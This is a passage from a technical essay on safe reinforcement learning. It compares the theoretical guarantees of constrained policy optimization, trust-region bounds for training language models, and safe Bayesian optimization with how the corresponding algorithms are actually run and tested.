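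To allow for all these errors, Achiam and colleagues added a "factor of safety". A separate network predicts the probability that the robot will soon enter an unsafe state, and the program adds this probability to the cost. The policy must keep the inflated cost under the limit, which leaves a margin for the true cost. The size of the margin depends on a tuned weight and prediction horizon, and no theorem relates it to the errors it is meant to cover.

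### How well the cost limits held

The original experiments used simulated robots in two kinds of task. In one, the robot was rewarded for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe region. In the other, it collected apples and avoided bombs. Achiam and colleagues plotted the average cost during training and did not count violations. On the simplest robot, the cost settled almost exactly at the limit, and on the others CPO enforced the limit approximately. CPO came close to the limit even without the added margin, and adding the margin removed most of the remaining excess.

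"Constrained Policy Optimization" compares CPO with a *Lagrangian method*, which subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and adjusts the weight according to the measured cost. For example, if the weight rises by 0.01 for each unit of cost above the limit, and the limit is 25, the weight rises by 0.1 in every round that the cost stays at 35. This method usually met the limit by the end of training but not throughout. In one task, the cost rose sharply when a four-legged robot learned to run, because the weight could not increase quickly enough.

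OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) was a harder test, with 18 constrained tasks in which a robot reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box among hazards, and the layout changes every episode. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei set a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode on average and ran each method three times on each task. The table gives their results at the end of training. Return and excess cost, which is the average cost above the limit, are both scaled so that unconstrained PPO scores 1.

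| Tasks | CPO: excess cost | CPO: return | TRPO-Lagrangian: excess cost | TRPO-Lagrangian: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 0.593 | 0.784 | 0.018 | 0.331 |
| Point robot | 0.353 | 1.005 | 0.014 | 0.565 |
| Car robot | 0.361 | 0.794 | 0.022 | 0.374 |
| Four-legged robot | 1.065 | 0.552 | 0.019 | 0.054 |

CPO exceeded the limit on nearly all the tasks, and on the four-legged robot it did no better than an algorithm that ignored the cost. A Lagrangian version of PPO had an excess cost of 0.026 over all 18 tasks, close to that of the TRPO version. The Lagrangian methods succeeded partly because the four-legged robot hardly moved, earning only 5 per cent of the normal return. But they also earned a substantial return on the two robots that roll or slide, so inactivity alone doesn't explain why they did better than CPO.

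Ray and colleagues note that this contradicts the 2017 result, and they attribute it to CPO's approximation errors on harder tasks. They also left out the predicted-danger margin that had compensated for such errors in 2017, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to CPO. But the Lagrangian methods also had no margin and rely on similar estimates. They probably did better because they use feedback. If the estimates are consistently too optimistic, the measured cost stays above the limit and the weight keeps rising until it corrects the error. CPO calculates its weight from scratch each round using the same optimistic estimates, so it can repeat the error indefinitely.

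*Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021) describes how Safety Gym exposed the limits of CPO, Achiam's earlier method, and led to an improved Lagrangian method whose weight also responds directly to the current excess. On all four Safety Gym tasks studied, the new method reduced the total excess cost over training for a wide range of settings. However, it has no equivalent of CPO's bound on each update, and Achiam warns that a policy can break its limit while the weight is still adapting.

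Later comparisons are more mixed. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended the benchmark, and *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) used eight of its tasks. The Lagrangian methods tended to oscillate around the limit on these tasks and converged less reliably to a safe policy than the paper's own method. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), CPO roughly met a cost limit of 0.5 on two small tasks where PPO-Lagrangian failed to converge. Neither method converged within a million steps on four others. These were side experiments with three runs each, so they are weak evidence against the Safety Gym results, but they show that the ranking depends on the task. None of the comparisons shows that CPO's theorem predicts the size of the violations.

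### Average cost and the worst episodes

Even if a program kept the average cost at exactly 25, a robot could complete 39 episodes with no cost and spend all 1,000 steps of the fortieth in a hazard. The average limit does restrict such episodes, but far too weakly for many uses. Because costs cannot be negative, at most 1 episode in 40 can cost 1,000, and at most 1 in 4 can cost 100 or more.

A limit of zero would close the gap, since the average can be zero only if practically every episode has zero cost. *SB-TRPO* argues for this limit wherever a violation would be catastrophic, on the grounds that a positive limit explicitly permits some failures. But existing methods struggle with a limit of zero, and CPO often achieves low cost but little reward.

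Another answer is to constrain the tail of the cost distribution. A *chance constraint* limits the probability that an episode's cost exceeds some value. *Conditional value at risk* is the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst 5 per cent. For the robot with one disaster in 40 episodes, the worst 5 per cent are two episodes costing 1,000 and 0, so its conditional value at risk is 500. A robot that incurs a cost of 25 in every episode has the same average cost but a conditional value at risk of 25.

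Estimating the tail is difficult because bad episodes are rare and the policy keeps changing. An earlier method, EVO, fits a statistical model to the extreme costs. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the costs of recent episodes with a reference distribution that the designer regards as safe. If the comparison passes a test, the method takes a step to increase reward. Otherwise, it takes a step to reduce cost. It uses CPO for the underlying optimization.

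They tested the methods on four navigation tasks with a limit of 25 and six runs each. The table shows the percentage of episodes within the limit during the last fifth of training, followed by the average return of those episodes.

| Task | CPO | EVO | SteinGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 25.8% (19.2) | 98.8% (3.7) | 98.7% (9.8) |
| PointCircle1 | 77.5% (47.2) | 99.0% (44.3) | 99.2% (46.2) |
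| CarGoal1 | 25.7% (22.9) | 99.7% (3.2) | 99.8% (12.7) |
| CarCircle1 | 57.8% (18.2) | 99.5% (15.6) | 99.7% (16.8) |

CPO limits the average cost across episodes, not the cost of each episode. A policy with an average cost of exactly 25 could easily exceed 25 in half its episodes, so the 57.8 per cent on CarCircle1 need not mean that the average was too high. On CarGoal1, however, CPO's average cost did exceed the limit for long periods. The tail methods kept nearly all episodes within the limit. On the two circle tasks this reduced reward only slightly, but on the goal tasks SteinGate's reward was only about half of CPO's, and EVO's was less than a fifth.

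These percentages measure how often episodes exceed the limit, not by how much. SteinGate's test also ignores the size of a violation, because it caps every cost at the limit before comparing them. An episode with a cost of 26 therefore counts the same as one with a cost of 1,000. Total cost can also hide a single dangerous moment. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) replaces total cost with a smooth approximation to the worst step of each drone flight, since one brief violation may be a collision.

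SteinGate also has a theorem, which bounds the tail risk after an update with high probability if a weight in the test is large enough for the size of the policy change and the length of the episode. The guarantee therefore depends on a derived constant, but the program accepts any non-negative weight, so a user can substitute a tuned one. Chemingui and colleagues also report that the method enforced the limit with only 8, 16 or 32 episodes per round. But if 1 episode in 100 is catastrophic, even a batch of 32 has a 72 per cent chance of containing none.

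## Trust regions in the training of language models

Developers use variants of PPO to teach language models to reason and to follow instructions. The prompt and the text written so far make up the state, and the next token is the action. The model usually receives one reward when its answer is complete, such as 1 for a correct solution to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one. A popular variant, GRPO, estimates the advantage of an answer by comparing its reward with the average reward of several answers to the same question.

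A language model's answer can run to thousands of tokens, and developers usually don't discount the reward, so the discount factor γ is 1. TRPO's theorem then guarantees nothing, because its penalty contains 1/(1 − γ)², which is infinite. Since late 2025, several groups have derived new bounds for answers of limited length and designed algorithms around them. Some of these bounds are hundreds of times tighter than the classical one, but in practice the algorithms still run far outside the range where the bounds guarantee improvement.

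### Why the error grows with the square of the length

Suppose the total variation between the old and new policies is at most α at every token. Before token t there have been t − 1 chances for the policies to choose differently, so the probability that their texts already differ is at most (t − 1)α. The surrogate's error at token t is at most 4α times that probability. Adding up the errors over an answer of T tokens gives

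$$|\text{error}| \leq \sum_{t=1}^{T} 4\alpha^2(t-1) = 2T(T-1)\alpha^2 \leq T(T-1)\,\delta$$

where δ is the largest KL divergence at any token. Doubling the length of the answer roughly quadruples the bound. With δ = 0.0001, the bound is 0.99 for 100 tokens, but for 4,096 tokens it is the vacuous 1,677 that Li and colleagues report. To bring it below 1, δ would have to be under 0.00000006, which would let a token's probability move from 50 per cent to about 50.02 per cent.

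### Two probabilities for the same token

In training on a simulated robot, the policy that collects the data and the policy being trained are identical at the start of each round. With language models they usually differ even then, because a fast software system generates the text and a separate one calculates the updates. The two systems store numbers at different precisions and add them in different orders. Computers round after each addition, so the order slightly changes the result.

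Some models amplify these rounding errors. A *mixture-of-experts* model sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and a tiny rounding difference can change which ones it uses. Li and colleagues give an example in which one system assigns a token a probability of 0.9 and the other about 0.001. Many developers also keep generating text while training continues, so some answers come from an older version of the model. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, trained on answers typically four or eight updates old.

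This mismatch undermines the original argument for guaranteed improvement. TRPO's theorem relies on being able to keep the old policy, which has a divergence of 0 and therefore no penalty. If the two systems disagree, the divergence is positive even when no parameter changes.

Numerical mismatch between the system that generates text and the system that trains on it interferes with PPO's clipping. Suppose the generating system gave a token a probability of 0.001, the training system gives it 0.9, and the answer was wrong. The probability ratio is 900 and the advantage is negative, so PPO's minimum selects the unclipped term, which multiplies the gradient by 900. That correction would be sensible if training had raised the token's probability that much, but here the ratio comes from the mismatch.

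In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested which probabilities a program should treat as the old policy. Many open-source programs recalculate them with the training system. When the researchers made this change to a method that had been stable, the mismatch grew and performance collapsed. This result is consistent with the bounds, which compare the new policy with the one that generated the text. Using the original probabilities also reduces the computation needed for training by about a quarter.

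### Tighter bounds

The classical calculation gives a loose bound. At δ = 0.0001, it bounds the probability that the texts differ by the last token by 29, so Li and colleagues first cap this number at 1. They then use the fact that KL divergences add up along a text, while total variation grows at most with the square root of that sum. This lowers the figure at the last token to 0.45, and the whole bound grows with T to the power 1.5.

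Another bound uses the KL divergence of the whole answer, averaged over texts sampled from the old policy. If this divergence is small, the texts are unlikely to differ at any position, and the bound grows only in proportion to T. The table gives the results for 4,096 tokens. The right-hand column also assumes limits on total variation that are somewhat tighter than those the KL limits imply.

| Bound | From KL limits alone | With total variation limits |
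|---|---|---|
| Classical | 1,677 | 839 |
| Probability capped at 1 | 113.8 | 79.9 |
| Square root of the summed KL | 35.0 | 24.7 |
| Whole-answer divergence | 8.2 | 4.1 |

The improvement is large, but even the lowest bound is vacuous. It guarantees a gain only if the surrogate predicts one of more than 4.1, and the reward can rise by at most 1. Li and colleagues nevertheless say their method enables "the first non-vacuous monotonic improvement guarantees" for long answers. Their formulas do give informative bounds at smaller divergences. The square-root bound falls below 1 when δ is under about 0.000003, a limit about 50 times looser than the classical one.

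The bottom row also depends on an assumed whole-answer KL divergence of 0.01, which Li and colleagues chose for illustration. If every token's divergence were at the limit of 0.0001, the total would be 0.41, so they assume the average token's divergence is about one fortieth of the limit. Without that assumption, the best KL bound is 35.

All of these bounds depend on the largest divergence at any token, which can stay large even when the average is limited. In Li and colleagues' proof, the two policies have a divergence of 1 after a half-finished sentence that appears with probability p, and they agree everywhere else. The whole-answer divergence is p, which can be as small as we like. The expected rewards also differ by at most p, so the maximum matters less for average reward than for preventing rare but serious harm.

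### Discarding whole answers

*Trust Region Masking* discards a whole answer if the KL divergence at any of its tokens, calculated over the full vocabulary, exceeds δ. Li and colleagues argue that dropping only the offending tokens would not restore the guarantee, because the theorem's condition concerns the two policies, and removing a token from the training calculation changes neither. This is correct, but removing a whole answer does not change the policies either. They acknowledge this in a remark on the theorem, writing that masking "does not close a population-level gap".

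The theorem requires the divergence to be at most δ in every context the model could reach. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^20,480 possible texts of 4,096 tokens, so nobody can check this condition directly. If it fails, the bound does not apply, no matter how many answers the program discards.

Li and colleagues state this openly, and they recommend keeping the share of accepted answers, which they use to test the condition, above 70 per cent. By their own theorem, however, a single rejected answer shows that the condition is false. An acceptance rate of 70 per cent may be a reasonable sign that training is healthy, but it means that 30 per cent of the answers contain a violation.

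They also prove a bound that doesn't need the condition. It reduces the guaranteed improvement by the share of rejected answers, the whole-answer total variation and an allowance for errors on the accepted answers. The first term alone lowers the guarantee by 0.3 when 30 per cent of answers are rejected. The allowance can grow exponentially with length unless one assumes the original condition again. If each token's probability can change by about 0.1 per cent (a factor of e^0.001), the combined change over 4,000 tokens can reach a factor of 55. The bound is also for a slightly different objective from the one the program optimises.

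Discarding whole answers also removes long answers more often than short ones, because they contain more tokens that might break the limit. If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking it, the program keeps about 90 per cent of answers with 1,000 tokens, 66 per cent of those with 4,096 and 19 per cent of those with 16,384. Training would then favour short answers even where a problem needs long reasoning. Li and colleagues propose variants that adjust for length, some of which replace the maximum with an average over the answer.

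### The thresholds in the experiments

Li and colleagues experimented on a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on maths problems and tested on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. One version of their program discarded an answer if any token's divergence exceeded 0.05. This threshold is 500 times the value in their table and allows a token's probability to move from 50 per cent to about 65 per cent. For answers of 4,096 tokens, the classical bound at this threshold is about 839,000. Their own bounds give about 2,600, or about 180 if the whole-answer divergence is still 0.01.

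Another version discarded an answer if its *average* divergence exceeded 0.001. The theorem does not cover this version because it requires a limit on the maximum divergence, so Li and colleagues label the version's guarantee as weaker.

Both versions trained stably and kept improving on the test. PPO-style clipping made training less stable than simply weighting each token by its probability ratio. With looser thresholds, 0.1 for the maximum and 0.002 for the average, training failed under either rule alone but succeeded when both were used. Li and colleagues suggest that the maximum catches outliers while the average limits gradual drift. The results support masking as a way to stabilise training, but they don't test the guarantee. Testing it would require at least the acceptance rates, which Li and colleagues do not give in their account of the experiments.

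### Maximum or average

Qi and colleagues derived bounds of both kinds. One contains the maximum divergence and grows with T², like the classical bound. The other contains only an average:

$$J(\pi_{new}) - J(\pi_{old}) \geq L' - 4\bar{D}$$

Here L′ is the improvement that the surrogate predicts, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. D̄ is the total variation summed over an answer's tokens and averaged over the old policy's answers. Qi and colleagues recommend this bound for long answers because it has no T² term.

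However, this bound can never guarantee an improvement. The predicted improvement L′ is at most 2D̄, because the total variation at each token also limits how much the surrogate can gain there. The penalty is therefore always at least twice the predicted improvement. Achiam's bound has the same problem at discount factors above one half if ε, the largest expected advantage, is set to its worst-case value. The new bound can still limit a fall in reward. To keep the fall below 0.1 on answers of 4,096 tokens, the average total variation per token would have to be about 0.000006.

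Qi and colleagues' algorithm, DPPO, doesn't enforce either bound. It addresses a different weakness of PPO, whose probability ratio poorly measures how much a policy has changed. If a rare token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although only about 1 per cent of the probability has moved. Yet PPO allows a common token to fall from 0.99 to 0.80, a ratio of 0.81, which moves 19 per cent of the probability. DPPO instead measures the change in probability, and ignores a token when that change exceeds a tuned threshold and the update would increase it further.

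Qi and colleagues tested DPPO on 1,460 maths problems that their starting model could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should eventually solve them all. DPPO came close, but methods with no trust region collapsed, even at a learning rate of about one millionth. The researchers then looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent the collapse. They found that they only needed to block updates that had lowered a token's probability by more than 0.5 in an answer with a negative advantage. These made up at most 0.5 per cent of all updates. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose to prevent the collapse.

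This is good evidence for watching individual tokens, because such changes barely affect an average. If 1 token in 200 changes by 0.5 and the rest stay the same, the average change is 0.0025.

Hu and colleagues instead discard an answer when the average divergence over its tokens exceeds a threshold, between 0.001 and 0.01 in their experiments. They reject the maximum because it depends on a single token and tends to rise with the length of the answer. Their main theoretical bound still contains a maximum, taken over all possible texts at each position. They also prove a bound that uses only average divergence, but it multiplies the divergence at each token by the number of tokens that follow, so for long answers it is much looser than Qi and colleagues' bound.

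FlashREINFORCE also estimates each divergence from the probability of the token that the model sampled. If that probability stays the same while the probabilities of other tokens change, the estimate is zero. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that passing their test therefore "provides no corresponding upper bound" on the true divergence. PPO and the simplest version of DPPO have the same limitation.

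Hu and colleagues trained two models on the same 1,460 problems, one with their test and one without it. The two were about equally accurate for roughly 4,000 updates. After about 5,900 updates, the model trained with the test scored 33.7 per cent on AIME problems, against 30.6 per cent for the other. It was ahead at all seven late checkpoints, but these come from a single pair of runs. The measured divergences were similar, at 0.00090 and 0.00095, both far below the threshold of 0.005. In another experiment the test rejected only 0.13 per cent of answers. So if the test helps, it does so by removing a few extreme answers, which fits Qi and colleagues' finding that a small share of updates causes most of the damage.

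The run without the test also complicates Qi and colleagues' conclusion that a trust region is essential. It used the same starting model and problems and a similar learning rate, but levelled off instead of collapsing. FlashREINFORCE also differs in using each batch for a single update and giving long and short answers equal weight, both of which probably help.

Hu and colleagues also compared discarding whole answers with discarding individual tokens, using a threshold of 0.001 for both. The version that discarded tokens collapsed after about 1,200 updates, while the other was stable for more than 2,100. Hu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the discarded tokens' influence on the text that follows them. But the comparison is uneven because a limit of 0.001 on every token is much stricter than the same limit on an answer's average. DPPO also works on individual tokens and was stable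 with looser thresholds.

None of these experiments can settle whether the average is enough for safety. They measure average reward or accuracy, mostly on maths problems, and a rare harmful answer would hardly affect either.

### The 2015 substitution again

Eleven years after TRPO, researchers still prove theorems about the maximum KL divergence and then limit a different quantity in practice. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from TRPO's bound, with the largest KL divergence taken over all prompts. It then replaces the maximum with an average over the current batch "for tractability", almost exactly as Schulman and colleagues did in TRPO.

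The rule derived from the averaged problem allows larger changes for answers with larger advantages. With eight answers to a question, the upper clipping limit is 0.005 if only one is correct, and it shrinks towards 0.003 as more are correct. The shape of the rule comes from theory, but both end points are tuned constants. The derivation concerns the probability of the whole answer, whereas the program clips the average ratio per token. With a limit of 0.005, that ratio can reach 1.005, which allows the probability of a 1,000-token answer to grow by a factor of 147.

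In tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the adaptive rule scored 17.9 per cent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 16.2 per cent for a fixed limit. The average over six maths benchmarks rose only from 37.7 to 37.9 per cent. As Jia and colleagues intended, the rule seems to help mainly on hard problems, where correct answers are rare. They acknowledge that their derivation is exact only for a batch with a single prompt.

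Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*, extend TRPO's theorem to a wide family of divergences. Keeping the maximum of any of them small enough guarantees improvement. The penalty still contains 1/(1 − γ)², which is infinite without discounting, so the guarantee does not cover undiscounted training. Because solving the exact problem takes too much computation, their program clips each token according to an estimate from that token alone. Compared with standard GRPO, their best version improved average maths scores by 50 per cent and coding scores by 14 per cent. The theorem cannot explain these large gains, because the program does not limit the maximum divergence.

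### Stricter limits for early tokens

Changing a token in an answer can affect every token after it, so earlier changes can affect more of the answer. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) account for this in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* with a bound that multiplies the divergence at each token by the number of tokens still to come. Their algorithm, CPPO, modifies DPPO with stricter limits at the start of an answer and a budget for the divergence accumulated so far.

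For the smaller models, the limit on total variation is 0.15 at the first token and rises steadily to about 0.19 at the last. The budget allows an average of about 0.015 per token. If the first 100 tokens have used 1.6 against a budget of 1.5, the limit for the next token falls from 0.15 to 0.05. The program ignores that token if its divergence exceeds 0.05 and the update would increase it further.

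The bound is tighter than DPPO's, but it still grows with T². With these settings and 4,096 tokens, it is about 94,000, compared with about 755,000 for a uniform limit of 0.15. The program also loosens its limit much less over the course of an answer than the theory suggests. The limit rises by only a quarter, while the weight on a token's divergence in the bound falls almost to zero by the end. For models without earlier instruction training, the program sets the budget partly from each answer's own divergences, so an answer that has drifted further can receive up to twice the minimum budget.

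Mao and colleagues compared several of these methods on the same training problems. The table shows average percentage scores on three years of the AIME. "Base" models have had no instruction training. The largest model is a mixture-of-experts model.

| Method | What it limits | 1.7B | 1.7B Base | 8B Base | 30B Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Ratio at each token | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
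| DPPO | Divergence at each token | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| Trust Region Masking | Maximum over the answer | 25.2 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
| Trust Region Masking | Average over the answer | 26.9 | 11.7 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
| CPPO | Divergence at each token and running average | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

CPPO had the highest score on every model. It used the same divergence measure and base threshold as DPPO, so the difference probably comes from the position weights and the budget. When Mao and colleagues shuffled the position limits on one of the small models, the score fell, which suggests that stricter limits early in the answer help. However, the table gives each method's best score during training, so it doesn't show whether the score later declined. The other methods also mostly kept the settings from their original papers.

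The version of Trust Region Masking closest to the theorem, which limits the maximum, did worse than the averaging version on all four models. The gap was by far the largest on the 30B model, which had the longest answers, at up to about 16,000 tokens. A rule that discards an answer for one bad token would reject many answers of that length, especially in a mixture-of-experts model, where rounding errors can cause sudden jumps. DPPO and CPPO also check individual tokens, but they exclude only the bad token and still train on the rest of the answer.

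## Safe Bayesian optimization with a fixed confidence multiplier

Engineers often tune a drone's controller by flying the drone, and doctors adjust a brain implant for tremor by watching how the patient responds. A bad setting can crash the drone or harm the patient, so every trial has to be safe. In 2015 Yanan Sui and colleagues published *SafeOpt*, an algorithm that looks for the best setting under this restriction, and proved that, with high probability, it never tries an unsafe one. Their proof uses a specific confidence multiplier, β_t, but most programs replace it with a constant such as 2.

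### How SafeOpt chooses a setting

The user starts with at least one safe setting and a way to measure safety after each trial, such as a drone's smallest distance to an obstacle. Suppose each measurement gives a score, and a setting is safe if its true score is 0 or more. The measurements are noisy, and the scores of untried settings are unknown.

SafeOpt predicts scores with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model in which similar settings tend to have similar scores. For every setting x, the model gives a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). The *kernel* is a formula that determines how strongly the scores of two settings are correlated, and its *length scale* determines how quickly the correlation fades as the settings get further apart.

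Say the model initially predicts 0 for every setting, with a standard deviation of 1, and the first trial measures 0.9 with negligible noise. For a setting whose correlation with the first is 0.95, the prediction becomes 0.86 and the standard deviation 0.31. For a correlation of 0.9, they are 0.81 and 0.44. SafeOpt then calculates a cautious lower limit for each setting:

$$\mu(x) - \beta_t\,\sigma(x)$$

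With a multiplier of 2, the limit is 0.23 for the closer setting and −0.06 for the other. Only the closer one joins the *safe set*, the settings the program may try.

SafeOpt selects from the settings in the safe set that might be the best or that might enlarge the safe set if measured. It tries the one with the widest range of plausible values. The measurement reduces σ nearby, which raises the lower limits there and usually brings more settings into the safe set, so the search spreads outwards from the initial setting.

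The multiplier controls how fast the safe set grows. With a common bell-shaped kernel, SafeOpt classifies settings within 0.43 length scales of the example's first measurement as safe if the multiplier is 2, but only those within 0.09 length scales if it is 10. SafeOpt searches a finite grid, so it may never leave its starting point if the nearest grid points are outside that range.

### What the derived multiplier requires

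The most common formula for the multiplier comes from a 2017 theorem by Sayak Ray Chowdhury and Aditya Gopalan:

$$\beta_t = B + R\sqrt{2\left(I_{t-1} + 1 + \ln\frac{1}{\text{failure allowance}}\right)}$$

R describes the measurement noise. Large errors must be no more common than they would be under a normal distribution with standard deviation R. I is the most information the trials so far could have provided about the function. It depends on the kernel and grows with the number of trials. The failure allowance covers all settings and trials in the run together.

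Allowing a smaller chance of failure increases the multiplier only slightly. With B = 10, R = 0.1 and I = 20, the multiplier is 10.72 for an allowed failure chance of 1 in 100 and 10.75 for 1 in 1,000. Nearly all of the multiplier comes from B, the upper limit on the norm of the unknown function.

The norm depends on the kernel. The theorem covers sums of bumps with the kernel's shape, and limits of such sums. A single bump of height 2 has a norm of 2, and the sum of 25 such bumps, far apart, has a norm of 10. A function never rises above its norm, but its norm can be far larger than its maximum height, so an engineer who knows the plausible range of scores still has no upper limit on the norm.

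The formula is so conservative because it has to work for every function whose norm is at most B, including one an adversary chose to mislead the program.

### Why programs use 2, 3 or 4

In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig used SafeOpt to tune a real four-rotor drone. They extended the theorem to several safety constraints, then simplified the program by removing its need for a limit on how steeply the function can change. They proved that the trials remain safe without this limit, but could no longer prove that the search explores everything it safely could. They also point out that the safety proof still works if the information actually gained replaces the maximum, I.

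Their last change is to set the multiplier to 2, and no such proof covers it. They warn that the derived multiplier may be "impractically conservative for experiments". They describe a constant multiplier as roughly limiting the probability of failure in each trial instead of over the whole run.

If the model's normal distributions are right, a score falls more than 2 standard deviations below its prediction about 2.3 per cent of the time. For multipliers of 3 and 4, the figures are 0.13 and 0.003 per cent. The chance of at least one unsafe trial grows with the number of trials. In 30 independent trials, all exactly at the edge of the safe set, it is about 50 per cent with a multiplier of 2 and about 4 per cent with a multiplier of 3. Most trials are not at the edge, so the real risk would be lower.

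The larger problem is that this calculation treats the unknown function as a random draw from the model, which the theorem does not assume. If the function's norm is 10, the proof requires a multiplier above 10, more than five times the fixed value of 2.

Even so, the drone flew safely when Berkenkamp and colleagues let the program adjust two numbers in its controller, within a range that included settings certain to cause a crash. Over 30 test flights, each with a one-metre change of position, the program found a controller that responded quickly and smoothly, and none of the settings it tried fell below the safety threshold. This shows that a multiplier of 2 can work on real hardware, but it is a single run.

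Other groups set the multiplier to 3 or 4. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues reviewed this practice in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* and knew of no earlier implementation that used the derived multiplier.

### How often a multiplier of 2 fails

Fiedler and colleagues first tested whether the whole true function lies within 2 standard deviations of the prediction. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10. For each function, they created 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements and fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each data set. Part of the function fell outside the range in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across the 100 functions.

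That standard deviation is larger than the average, which shows that the failure rate depends strongly on the function. It would be only about 45 if every function had the same 27 per cent chance of a violation, and about 4,450 if every function failed either always or never. The measured value is much closer to 4,450, so a multiplier of 2 must have almost always worked for many functions and almost always failed for others.

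An engineer with only one machine doesn't know which kind of function it has, so the average of 27 per cent is a poor estimate of that machine's risk. A larger constant would protect more machines but slow the search on those where 2 was already enough.

This test is harsher than a real run of SafeOpt. The measurements covered only the interval from 0 to 1, but the function had to stay within the range everywhere from −2 to 2. Far from the data, the model predicts roughly 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so any function whose value goes beyond 2 there fails regardless of the measurements. SafeOpt would not try settings there until its measurements had spread that far. An error in the range is also harmless if SafeOpt never tries the affected settings, or if they are safe anyway.

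Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions with a norm of 10. They allowed a 1 per cent chance of failure. The table compares a fixed multiplier of 2 with the derived multiplier for different values of B, the assumed limit on the norm. "Performance" is how far the chosen setting's value was above the safety threshold, as a percentage of the best possible margin. The last column is for LoSBO, an alternative algorithm they developed.

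| | Fixed at 2 | B = 2.5 | B = 10 (correct) | B = 20 | LoSBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that never started | 1.93% | 3.16% | 30.40% | 68.34% | 0.018% |
| Unsafe runs, average | 3.95% | 0.859% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe runs, worst function | 28.62% | 13.38% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Performance | 88.75% | 88.76% | 82.45% | 76.69% | 90.90% |

On the worst function, 2,862 of the 10,000 runs with the multiplier fixed at 2 (about 29 per cent) tried at least one unsafe setting. The average over all functions was about 4 per cent. With the derived multiplier and the correct norm, none of the runs was unsafe.

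The theorem limits the failure probability to 1 per cent for each function separately, so the average over all functions is the wrong figure to check. With B = 2.5, only 0.859 per cent of all runs were unsafe, but 13 per cent of runs on the worst function were.

The table also shows why people prefer a fixed multiplier. Even with the correct norm, which no real user would have, 30 per cent of runs with the derived multiplier never started. Doubling B as a precaution raised this to 68 per cent.

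### Restoring the proof

Fiedler and colleagues call SafeOpt with a properly derived multiplier *Real-β-SafeOpt*. Their formula for the multiplier, based on Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's 2012 doctoral thesis, uses the settings tried so far instead of the maximum information, I. The formula is easy to evaluate and fully restores the proof.

It still contains B, which engineers have no known way to derive. Several of the mathematical descriptions that Fiedler and colleagues reviewed express the norm as a maximum over finite sets of points, so sampling the function can only give a lower bound on the norm.

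The safety guarantee also requires a correct kernel. When Fiedler and colleagues gave Real-β-SafeOpt a length scale four times too long, 943 of 10,000 runs on one function were unsafe. A length scale that is too long makes the model's uncertainty too small at settings far from those already tried, and the proof doesn't cover this error.

A more recent approach is to estimate the norm during the run. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) describes an algorithm that deliberately overestimates the norm from the data, and proves a safety guarantee for it. The overestimate is necessary because a function fitted to the measurements tends to have a smaller norm than the true function. But no finite number of measurements can rule out a narrow spike between them, which could make the norm arbitrarily large. Such a guarantee must therefore also assume something about which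 functions are likely or possible. That assumption may be easier to defend than a number for B, but the user still cannot confirm it from the data alone.

### Taking the multiplier out of the safety check

LoSBO, short for *Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization*, uses the Gaussian process to decide which safe setting to try but not to decide which settings are safe. For safety it needs a limit on the measurement error, E, and a limit on how fast the score can change, L, known as a *Lipschitz constant*. If a trial at setting x measures y, another setting x′ joins the safe set when

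$$y - E - L\,\lvert x - x'\rvert \geq 0$$

The proof starts from the measurement y at x. The true score there is at least y − E, where E is the largest possible error, and it can fall by at most L for each unit of distance from x. If y is 0.9, E is 0.1 and L is 2, every setting within 0.4 units of x is safe.

If both limits are correct, this guarantee holds in every run and for any multiplier. Fiedler and colleagues also used 2 in LoSBO, but here a poor choice can only make the search less efficient, and users can safely adjust the multiplier during a run. In the table, LoSBO had no unsafe runs, almost always started and had the best performance.

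But LoSBO had an advantage in these tests. Fiedler and colleagues calculated the steepest slope of each function on a fine grid and added 10 per cent, so LoSBO always had a nearly perfect value for L. SafeOpt used the same L, but its safety also depended on the multiplier. The table therefore shows how well LoSBO works when its precondition holds. In the example above, if the true slope could reach 3 instead of 2, the score at a distance of 0.4 could be as low as −0.4.

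*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* makes this objection, arguing that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as the norm. Fiedler and colleagues agree that estimating the constant from trials is unsuitable, because those trials would already have to be safe. But in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, they argue that engineers can often find it using physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and they leave it to the user to judge each case.

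I find that a real improvement over the norm.

A slope has a direct meaning for a particular machine, such as how much closer to an obstacle a drone can fly when one controller parameter changes by 0.1. An engineer can argue about that figure with colleagues or check it in a simulator, but nobody yet knows how to do the same for a norm.

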